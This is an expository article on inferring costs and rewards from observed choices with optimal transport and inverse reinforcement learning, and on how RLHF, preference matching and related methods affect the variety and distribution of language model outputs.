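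In one test, they placed 20 random points in a square, used the squared distances between them as costs, and generated 20 couplings with different totals and about 1% noise in each entry. Fitting all the couplings together gave a relative error of 1.2% in the costs. Estimating a cost from each coupling and averaging the results gave 2.2%, and using a single coupling gave 14.7%. These errors are meaningful only once some restriction has selected one cost from the set, so they measure how well the method handles noise, not whether it resolves the ambiguity.

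Bao and colleagues also estimated one symmetric cost table from taxi trips between 100 zones of New York in six time windows, such as weekday mornings. Their predictions overlapped with the actual flows in the test data by 95.7%, compared with 94.9% for the average of separate estimates and 65.7% for a standard model in which traffic declines with distance. Most of the improvement over the standard model came from the flexible cost table rather than from fitting the time windows together. In a third test, on a year of purchases from an online shop, the method recommended products more accurately than suggesting the most popular ones.

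### Estimating the surplus

A real dataset may contain more possible pairs than observations, so researchers usually describe each side by a few characteristics. Dupuy, Galichon and Sun (2017), in *Estimating matching affinity matrix under low-rank constraints*, write the surplus as

$$\Phi(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,x_i\,y_j,$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>j</sub>* are characteristics of the two partners and *A<sub>ij</sub>* measures how strongly they attract or repel each other. For any guess of *A*, Sinkhorn scaling gives the predicted coupling. The best estimate is the *A* that makes the observed pairs most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to *A<sub>ij</sub>* is proportional to the observed average of *x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>j</sub>* minus the predicted one, so the algorithm raises *A<sub>ij</sub>* when the two characteristics occur together more often than the model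 predicts. It can't get stuck at a false optimum, because the log-likelihood is concave.

In the two-plan trial, let deletion be +1 and sorting −1, both for what people wanted and for what they chose. The average product is then 0.6 for both companies, which gives *A* = 0.69 in each case. Ma and colleagues found an algorithm for problems of this kind that adjusts the surpluses and the prices together. It needs about as much computation as one ordinary transport problem, instead of solving one for every guess.

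### Restrictions that select one answer

The formula with a single *A* assumes that both groups prefer their own plan equally strongly. It selects the story with the queue because of this assumption, not because of the data. Every other way of getting a unique answer also adds an assumption.

Ma and colleagues prove that the cost is unique if it is symmetric and its diagonal is zero. Zeros on the diagonal require *b<sub>x</sub>* = −*a<sub>x</sub>*, and symmetry then requires *a<sub>x</sub>* − *a<sub>y</sub>* = *a<sub>y</sub>* − *a<sub>x</sub>*, so all the *a*'s are equal and the extra terms cancel. These assumptions are reasonable for distances between places. For the folder, it is hard to believe that deleting the files of someone who wanted sorting is exactly as bad as sorting the files of someone who wanted deletion, as symmetry would require. Small violations of symmetry can matter too.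 When Chiu and colleagues added tiny random deviations to a symmetric cost, the algorithm that enforces symmetry had relative errors of 0.1% to 1%, about ten times those of their own method.

A more flexible restriction is to assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. *Learning from Samples* (Andrade, Peyré and Poon, 2025) shows when data determine the weights. If the totals are fixed, the features must still vary independently after their row and column averages are subtracted. A feature such as "this behaviour is easy to undo" fails this test because it has the same value for every intention. An observer can't learn how much people value reversibility in general, but can learn whether nervous users value it more than confident ones. With *n* observations, the error is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. However, the guarantee weakens exponentially as the possible costs grow relative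 to ε, which makes sense because people then rarely choose anything unexpected.

Andrade and colleagues also point out that replacing fixed totals with penalties can remove some or all of the ambiguity. In the earlier review example, the company reviewed 146 of 200 requests against a target of 100. An observer could calculate the value of an extra review as 2 ln(146/54) ≈ 2, but would need to know the target and the strength of the penalty, κ<sub>2</sub> = 2, from another source.

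Chiu and colleagues assign probabilities to all the possible costs. Their algorithm explores this set by repeatedly rescaling rows and columns at random. Within the set, the final probabilities are proportional to the prior ones, so even perfect data can't correct a bad prior about general merit. They applied this to migration between nine European countries from 2002 to 2007, hiding one number at a time and predicting it from the rest. The predictions were 7,462 (true value 6,635), 12,349 (true value 16,560) and 3,699 (true value 452). The last is about eight times the true value, which suggests caution about using such models to predict what rare groups of users want.

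### Marriages in the Netherlands and India

Dupuy and colleagues applied these methods to 1,155 young Dutch couples, using 26 characteristics for each spouse, including education, height, health, personality and attitudes to risk. The matrix *A* then has 676 entries, which is a lot to estimate from so few couples. They therefore added a penalty that favours matrices of low rank, in which a few combinations of characteristics account for all the attraction.

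They chose the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on couples they had left out, and the resulting matrix had rank 12. Three combinations accounted for about half the total affinity. The first was mainly education, for both men and women. The second was personality, but the traits differed by sex, with being disciplined counting most for men and being easily hurt for women. An earlier analysis had hidden this difference by merging such traits into broad factors like conscientiousness.

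The second dataset had 284 couples from Bengali families who had advertised for a spouse in a newspaper, fewer than the 361 entries to estimate. The estimated rank was 10, and belonging to the Brahmin caste dominated the first combination. The penalty also has to resolve an ambiguity, because everybody belongs to exactly one of eight caste categories, and adding the same number to the affinity of men of every caste with a given type of woman doesn't affect who marries whom.

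These estimates describe who matches with whom. The importance of education means that educated people tend to marry each other, but we can't tell from this whether everybody would like an educated spouse, because such a preference is a column term. Similarly, if an assistant's expert users were strongly matched with detailed answers, beginners might also want detailed answers but have to wait too long for them.

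### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from somebody's actions, but Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many rewards generally explain the same behaviour. A constant reward, for example, explains any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore selected the reward that most clearly favoured the observed policy over the alternatives.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out the exact ambiguity for somebody who maximises reward plus entropy. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, the possible rewards are

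$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where λ is the temperature, γ is the weight on the future, and *T* gives the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′. The number *v*(*s*) represents how good it is to be in a situation, and the observer can choose it freely for each one. If γ = 0, only the row term *v*(*s*) remains. There is no column term because nothing limits how often the person may take an action.

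When the future matters, the free numbers can change which action seems better apart from its later effects. Someone may archive old files because they like archives or because they might need the files next month. Watching them clean up a borrowed laptop that they have to return the same day would help distinguish these reasons. Cao and colleagues prove that observations under two different values of the discount factor γ, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to several experts who share a reward but face different environments or discount the future differently. In transport, new totals don't help in this way because they change only terms that were already free.

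Language models often learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that somebody prefers *y* to *y*′ depends only on *r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′), so adding a number to *r* that depends only on the prompt *x* doesn't change that probability. But comparisons reveal general merit, because one rater's choice doesn't prevent another rater from choosing the same response. The second company could ask its users which plan they would choose if there were no wait, and the answers would distinguish the two explanations.

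Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a criterion: the data are sufficient for a purpose if all the rewards that fit them lead to the same result. Their paper is about sequential decisions, but the criterion also applies to couplings, provided that ε is the same for everybody:

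| Question | Coupling with fixed totals | Free choices or comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which coupling is best for new fixed totals? | Yes | Yes |
| Who gains more from a scarce review, Ana or Ben? | Yes | Yes |
| What is best for one intention if nothing is scarce? | No | Yes |
| Was Ana better served than Ben? | No | No |

Forecasts of taxi traffic or marriages therefore don't need the missing terms when the totals are known. However, an assistant whose behaviour totals aren't fixed needs the answer to the third question. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so no algorithm can recover that answer from the coupling.

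### When people don't choose what they prefer

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't confirm this. The same actions could come from someone who pursues their goals well, someone with the opposite goals who pursues them as badly as possible, or someone who has no goals and follows habits. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one. In the two-plan trial, if we reversed the sign of every surplus and assumed that people choose what they like least, both tables would fit as well as before.

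Nobody believes that about real users, but ordinary biases are harder to dismiss. Suppose deletion is the first button on the second company's screen and people tend to choose the first button. If this bias is equally strong for everybody, it acts like a column term and provides a third explanation of the table. The cross-ratio is still 16, because a bias unrelated to what people want doesn't affect this part of the estimate. It would be affected if people who wanted sorting were also in more of a hurry, and so favoured the first button more. The company can test for a bias towards the first button by randomising the button order.

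### When nobody records the intention

The most important information, what each person wanted, came from the trial's survey. Real logs contain instructions and behaviours but not intentions, which value learning is supposed to discover. Li and colleagues also assume they can observe individual matches, and distinguish their problem from ecological inference, which tries to learn about individuals from aggregate data.

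The earlier audit could narrow down the intentions from totals only by assuming that everybody was happy. Without that assumption, the totals in the two-plan trial are compatible with any cross-ratio.

A company might instead guess the intention from the user's words. Suppose it guesses wrongly for a random 10% of the first company's users. Each right pair then appears to have a share of 0.37 and each wrong pair 0.13, so the cross-ratio falls from 16 to about 8, and the estimated preference for the right plan falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The company would conclude that people are less particular than they are. If it guessed the intention from the chosen plan, everybody would appear to have got exactly what they wanted. The cross-ratio would then be infinite, and the company would conclude that people are more particular than they are.

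Treating the intention as a hidden variable still requires more data. A table of two instructions against two behaviours contains three independent numbers, but a model with two hidden intentions has five unknowns: the share of one intention, and the probabilities of one instruction and one behaviour under each intention. If each person instead makes three separate two-way choices with the same intention in mind, there are seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is generally enough to separate the people with each intention into groups. But somebody still has to work out what each group wants, and people's intentions may change between choices.

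The company could also ask a random sample of users afterwards what they wanted, and use the answers to estimate how often its guesses are wrong. This requires no new theory, but someone whose folder is now tidy may wrongly remember wanting that all along.

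## Soft targets in language model training

The companies in the two-plan trial could also use people's choices to train the assistant itself. Developers usually train language models on raters' comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. If 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, the developer must decide whether the trained model should always give A or give it 60% of the time. A soft target is a probability distribution over responses, such as 60:40, used as the training goal in place of one correct answer. The standard method also has a soft target, but that target rarely matches the raters' shares.

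### The distribution that training aims for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with a reference model, a language model that the developer has already trained on example responses. The developer then fits a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which A beats B with probability *e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup>/(*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>). Finally, the developer adjusts the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the reference:

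$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

Here *x* is the prompt, so it represents an instruction rather than an intention. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the earlier β, which measured how rational a person is. The penalty limits how much the model can exploit errors in the learned reward.

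To solve the problem, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, the objective then equals β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

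This is the softmax rule with a prior. It has the same form as the rule for a decision maker who is penalised for acquiring information, except that the developer fixes the prior before training and the prior can differ from prompt to prompt. Each prompt is a separate problem, and nothing fixes an overall total for any behaviour, so if more people ask for poems, the model writes more poems. Standard training is therefore not a transport problem with two sets of totals.

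### From 60:40 to 98:2

A 60:40 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Dividing this gap by β = 0.1 gives 4.1, so if the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. The result also depends on the reference:

| β | A's share, reference 50:50 | A's share, reference 10:90 | A's share, reference 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 12% | 92% |
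| 1 | 60% | 14% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 99.8% |

With an even reference, β = 1 reproduces the raters' shares exactly. With the 10:90 reference, β would have to be about 0.16 to do the same. With the 90:10 reference, no value of β works, because any reward in A's favour pushes its share above 90%. A developer who uses one β for every prompt can't correct for all of these cases.

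Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the trained model. They trace it mainly to lopsided reference models, and say a small β makes the bias worse. The bias remains even if the reward represents human preferences perfectly. When they drew two responses per prompt from their reference models, one was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten extra tokens, each with probability one half, make a response 1,024 times less likely.

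*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training in general. Differences in reward have exponential effects on probability, so a β of 0.001 leaves effectively one answer. If two answers have the same reward, as correct solutions to a maths problem usually do, training preserves their relative probabilities from the reference model, so lowering β doesn't make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. On this account, a model can lose variety because its training worked as specified.

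*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability after training. Both this and the previous result are correct, but this guarantee is of little practical use because the remaining probability can be tiny. At β = 0.01 and with an even reference, B's probability is about one in 400 quadrillion. Many developers don't use the penalty on tasks with checkable answers. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes β = 0 as common there, and this setting favours putting all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

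### Deriving the matching regularizer

Xiao and colleagues look for a different regularizer *R* that would restore the 60:40 split. For one prompt with *k* possible responses, write π<sub>*i*</sub> for the probability of response *i* and *r<sub>i</sub>* for its reward. The aim is that maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^k \pi_i\bigl(r_i + R(\pi_i)\bigr)$$

should give π<sub>*i*</sub> = *e*<sup>*r<sub>i</sub>*</sup>/Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*r<sub>j</sub>*</sup> for any rewards. With a multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities add up to one, the derivative with respect to π<sub>*i*</sub> gives

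$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \mu = 0.$$

At the desired solution, *r<sub>i</sub>* equals log π<sub>*i*</sub> plus a constant. The regularizer must therefore satisfy *R*(π) + π*R*′(π) = −log π + *c* for some constant *c*. The left-hand side is the derivative of π*R*(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants don't affect the optimum, because *C*<sub>1</sub> adds the same amount whatever the model does and the last term adds up to *kC*<sub>2</sub>. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy of the model's responses. Preference matching is therefore the softmax without a prior, at a temperature of exactly 1.

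The earlier problem of choosing a temperature does not arise here because the Bradley–Terry model already sets the scale of the rewards. A reward gap of 0.41 means a 60:40 split by definition. If a developer multiplied all the rewards by ten, the same formula would no longer give the correct splits.

The theorem assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. It guarantees agreement only with the reward model, so the trained model matches people only if the reward model does. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts where the response depends on opinion or preference.

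Another problem is that the theorem applies to exact texts, while people usually have preferences about what a text says. Suppose A can be worded in ten ways and B in only one, and raters prefer any wording of A to B by 60:40. Each wording of A then gets 1.5 times the probability of B, so the ten together get 15/16 of the total, or about 94%. The ordinary softmax had the same weakness when a designer added a duplicate method of archiving.

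### Tests on two language models

The pure version failed in practice. On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, it produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing among at each step, so the output was close to gibberish. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy term rewards the model for spreading probability over them. These strings play the same role as the million unacceptable behaviours in the earlier softmax example.

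Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. They call this conditional preference matching. To measure success, they drew pairs of responses and computed the divergence between the language model's relative probabilities and the reward model's. The table compares standard training with the conditional version at its best threshold in each setting:

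| Model | β | Divergence from reward model | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 4.82 → 5.64 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 6.64 → 6.78 | 1.84 → 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 6.81 → 7.08 | 1.85 → 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 24% to 41% but stayed far from zero. The largest improvement, at β = 0.1, is the least relevant to the 60:40 problem, because in that setting Xiao and colleagues divide the learned reward by β before matching it, which would make the target in the example 98:2. They justify this by suggesting that the rescaled reward may be closer to the true one.

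Entropy fell in all three settings, which is odd for a method that rewards variety. Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall to a concentration on responses above the threshold. Responses also became more than twice as long. Nobody asked people whether the new outputs reflected their preferences any better, since the test compares one model with another.

### When to match a distribution

Whether 60:40 is a better target than 98:2 depends on why people chose differently. Suppose raters with the intentions from the folder example compare the assistant's behaviours two at a time. They choose the one they accept, and pick at random if they accept both or neither. Deletion then beats both sorting and archiving by 70:30, while sorting and archiving tie. These results fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A preference-matching assistant would delete in 54% of cases and sort or archive in 23% each,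 which satisfies only 52% of people. An assistant given standard training, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that chooses evenly among the three behaviours, would delete almost every time and satisfy 70%.

If the assistant can't ask about that ambiguous instruction, preference collapse is therefore the better outcome, because choosing at random never helps with a single request. The same is true when the assistant is missing information that it can't look up.

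If people are indifferent, matching the proportions of raters' preferences does no harm but has no particular justification. Somebody who likes both rhymed and unrhymed birthday poems doesn't need the assistant to rhyme 60% of the time. Variety is useful when they ask for twenty ideas, but an even spread over good ideas may then suit them better than one in proportion to raters' preferences.

The case for matching a distribution is strongest when people disagree. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes "distributional pluralism", an idea from earlier work by Sorensen and others, as representing a population by matching its distribution of opinions. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey needs this, because a model that always gives the majority answer would leave out minority opinions. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing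 between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers are split 90:10 or 20:80. But the chain would learn more from one response that states the shares than from one that names a dish at random with the right probability.

Matching is a mistake when the minority answer is wrong or harmful. If one rater in ten prefers a response with a dangerous dose of a medicine because it sounds more confident, a perfectly matched model recommends that dose in one response out of ten. The reward gap is ln 9 whether the dissenters have unusual tastes or have missed an error. The concern is realistic, since errors in a response contributed to some of the splits that *Diverging Preferences* examined. Someone has to identify which prompts are matters of opinion before using the method, and the comparison data don't contain that information. When the majority is wrong, matching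 only makes the wrong answer less frequent.

### Soft labels from annotators

The shares can also disappear before the final training step. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict which response raters prefer. If *q* is the share of votes for each response and *p* is the model's prediction, the usual loss is

$$-\sum_y q_y\log p_y,$$

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A soft label keeps the votes as 0.6 and 0.4. A majority label replaces them with 1 and 0, and the best prediction becomes certainty. In a reward model, no finite gap between A and B can express certainty, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. Even β = 1 or a preference-matching regularizer can't restore the minority after that, because the reward no longer contains it. Training on each vote separately has the same optimum as a soft label and needs no new method.

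A reliable estimate of the share of people who would choose each label requires many votes. If a population is split 60:40, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time, and their votes can never split 60:40. With 25 annotators, the estimated share is still typically off by about ten percentage points. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each item, collecting 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 comparisons across 50 open-ended prompts. Annotators often disagreed about which response was better.

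Jiang and colleagues used the labels to test existing models, including 6 highly ranked reward models and 4 language models acting as judges. The models' scores agreed less with the average human rating when annotators disagreed and when responses were of similar quality. They conclude that such models handle equally good alternatives poorly. Agreement would fall somewhat even for a good model, because correlations are lower when the responses differ less and when the human averages are noisier.

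A soft label also does not record who chose which option. A 60:40 split could come from two groups with firm preferences, or from people who each choose the first option 60% of the time. Preference matching treats these populations the same, although only the first gives a developer a reason to serve different groups differently.

### How much variety training removes

Asking a model for a random weekday is a simple test because the target is clearly a uniform distribution. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 outputs Wednesday about 80% of the time, and four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it has to name a city.

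Sorensen and colleagues made a broader comparison of pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They used 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, drew 100 responses per task, and counted the different valid ones. The table shows averages over three model families (Gemma, Qwen and Llama), along with Spectrum Tuning, their own training method:

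| Prompt | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Pretrained models did worst when given only a description, because fewer than 20% of their answers were valid. When given examples, they produced about twice as many different valid answers as the instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning therefore makes a model much easier to use but makes its answers less varied.

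Sorensen and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with known distributions, such as survey answers from different countries and draws from an urn. Instruction-tuned models matched these distributions less closely than pretrained ones in 20 of 21 comparisons. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.083 for pretrained models and 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones. This is good evidence that some part of the usual training process distorts distributions. It doesn't show that β is responsible, because the process includes other steps, such as imitation of example responses. The models are fairly small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

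### Different words and different ideas

Most measures of variety depend on the rule for deciding whether two answers are the same. The counts above treat any two different strings as different answers. That works for names of cities, but it would count a joke and a copy with one word changed as two jokes.

Jiang and colleagues measured meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts are close together. They took 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity between a model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Random pairs of responses to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a reference for the scale, not a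 matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that pairs of responses to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas clearly differ, because they share a topic, length and style. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The responses are thus more alike than the shared prompt explains, but by far less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

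Counting ideas directly gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of these responses, and in 90.2% of the responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that the answers form two clusters, rivers and weavers, because weaving appeared in only 3.3% of Jiang and colleagues' set, but they don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. It is harder to determine whether this concentration is a loss, because the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time and nobody has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of it.

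They also tested whether rewording the prompt helps. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised one measure of the spread of embeddings from 13.8 to 44.8, which alone would have suggested that variety had tripled. The effective number of ideas, which equals the number of equally common ideas that would have the same entropy, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. But the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, which makes both results uncertain.

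### Changing the prompt or the target

Some of the concentration may come from the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. Even a small bias matters. Suppose raters choose the more familiar of two equally good jokes 55% of the time. If the reference model produces both jokes equally often, a model trained with β = 0.1 will produce the familiar one 88% of the time. The figure rises to 97% if the reference model already favours that joke 80:20.

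Their remedy requires no training. The user asks for several responses together with their probabilities, for instance "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities", and then draws one from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this with asking for all the answers, on questions with many correct ones. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The diversity seems to come mostly from the list, probably because a model can avoid repeating answers it has already written, whereas separate samples are generated independently. The probabilities are still useful if the user wants a distribution and not just a list.

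Other remedies change what training aims for. From the formula for π\*, two answers *y* and *y*′ end up equally likely when

$$r(y') - r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition to raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose two correct solutions both have reward 1 and the reference model produces them in a 90:10 ratio. At β = 0.1, adding 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22 to the second one's reward makes the target ratio 50:50. They report more varied outputs with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

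This target is close to an acceptance relation. It spreads probability evenly over all the responses that count as good, and stays near the reference when none do. It suits cases where people are indifferent among the good responses, but it doesn't reproduce the share of a population that prefers each one. It also depends on where the developer draws the line between good and bad, since a response just above the line becomes as likely as the best one.

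Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present *FlowRL* as a move from maximising rewards to matching a distribution. They trained models on maths problems. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, both standard algorithms. PPO was still more accurate on two of the six. A language model judged the variety of the solutions and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score.

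However, the form of FlowRL's target is not new, because its basic version is the reference probability multiplied by exp(15*r*), which is π\* with a penalty weight of 1/15. Zhu and colleagues also rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, so if half the attempts succeed, the exponential favours a correct solution over a wrong one by a factor of *e*<sup>30</sup>. Any variety in the target is therefore among the correct solutions, which keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. The details of training matter at least as much as the target. Without a correction for reusing solutions from earlier versions of the model, a smaller model's average score fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below GRPO's 32.5%. In maths, variety is only a way to find correct answers, because a program can check them and discard the bad ones.

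That use of variety is why developers want it even on tasks with one correct answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) notes that training on checkable tasks often raises accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. It suggests using a different divergence from the usual one. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that reversing the divergence is enough, since this changes the target but may still leave it concentrated on one answer. *PRISM* (2026) instead trains a model, before reinforcement learning begins, to produce different kinds of answers on demand, and reports that this preserves variety in maths and coding.

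Spectrum Tuning trains a model to match distributions using samples from them. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings, poems and random draws. Each training text contains a description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order, and the loss applies only to the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so its expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the source's distribution. This is soft-label training without explicit shares, because individual draws have the right distribution on average. The trained models fitted new distributions better than the pretrained ones in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. They performed worse than instruction-tuned models on general benchmarks and often failed to follow requirements such as "In five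 words", so they couldn't simply replace a chat assistant.

### Variety across samples and fit to one person

Variety across samples doesn't show whether each person gets what they want. If 60% of users want poems that rhyme, an assistant that rhymes 60% of its poems at random looks as varied as one that rhymes only for those users, but only the second satisfies everybody.

The second assistant needs to learn from what each person says or has chosen before. Spectrum Tuning also addresses this, because the model can use earlier outputs in a text to predict the next one. Many of its training texts each come from a single person, such as their answers to a series of survey questions. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to adjust to such evidence "in-context steerability".

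Instruction tuning reduced it too. In 76 accuracy comparisons, instruction-tuned models did significantly worse than pretrained ones in 35 and significantly better in 7. Instruction tuning more often improved results on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, so the models hadn't lost the general capacity to learn from examples. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong priors that a few examples can't override.

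Spectrum Tuning mostly restored the pretrained models' accuracy without exceeding it. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the pretrained, instruction-tuned and Spectrum-Tuned versions were right 42.1%, 40.4% and 42.6% of the time. These differences are small, and none of the versions predicted the answers well. The versions differed much more in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. The instruction-tuned version's confidence was off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for the pretrained version and 0.6 after Spectrum Tuning. An assistant that asks a question only when it is unsure what somebody wants would probably ask far too rarely if its confidence were like the instruction-tuned version's, however varied its outputs were.

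## Transport methods in preference learning and robotics

Several recent methods for training language models or robots solve a transport problem at every training step. They match rewards, tokens, training examples or moments in a video. None matches people's intentions to a system's behaviours, so their successes and failures are weak evidence about the many-to-many model. They are more informative about transport costs, because each method has to measure how far apart two things are.

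### Comparing rewards by rank

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is log(π(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)), where π is the model being trained and π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this training, so the reward is high if training has made the answer more likely. For each prompt, DPO trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher reward than the rejected one.

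Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, set a condition on all the answers together. At every percentile, the reward of the preferred answers should be at least as high as that of the rejected answers, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. Their method moves the rewards *u* of the preferred answers in a batch onto the rewards *v* of the rejected ones, at a cost of log(1 + *e*<sup>−β(*u* − *v*)</sup>). This cost is a convex function of *u* − *v*, so the cheapest coupling pairs the lowest reward with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The computer therefore only has to sort two lists, and training lowers

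$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)})}\bigr),$$

where *u*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th smallest reward.

Suppose a batch contains two requests, one about the folder and one for a poem. The preferred and rejected answers have rewards of 1 and 2 for the folder, and 3 and 0 for the poem. DPO compares 1 with 2 and 3 with 0, so it detects the error on the folder request. The sorted method ranks the preferred and rejected rewards separately, then compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2. Its condition holds even though the model gives the rejected folder answer a higher reward than the preferred one.

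Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a small language model, on more than 60,000 prompts with two answers each. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers, the model scored 31.3% when trained with their method. It scored 27.4% with DPO, and 27.7% and 24.9% with two similar methods, IPO and KTO. Before this training, it scored 17.1%. Results on six tests of knowledge and reasoning were mixed, and KTO did best on school mathematics.

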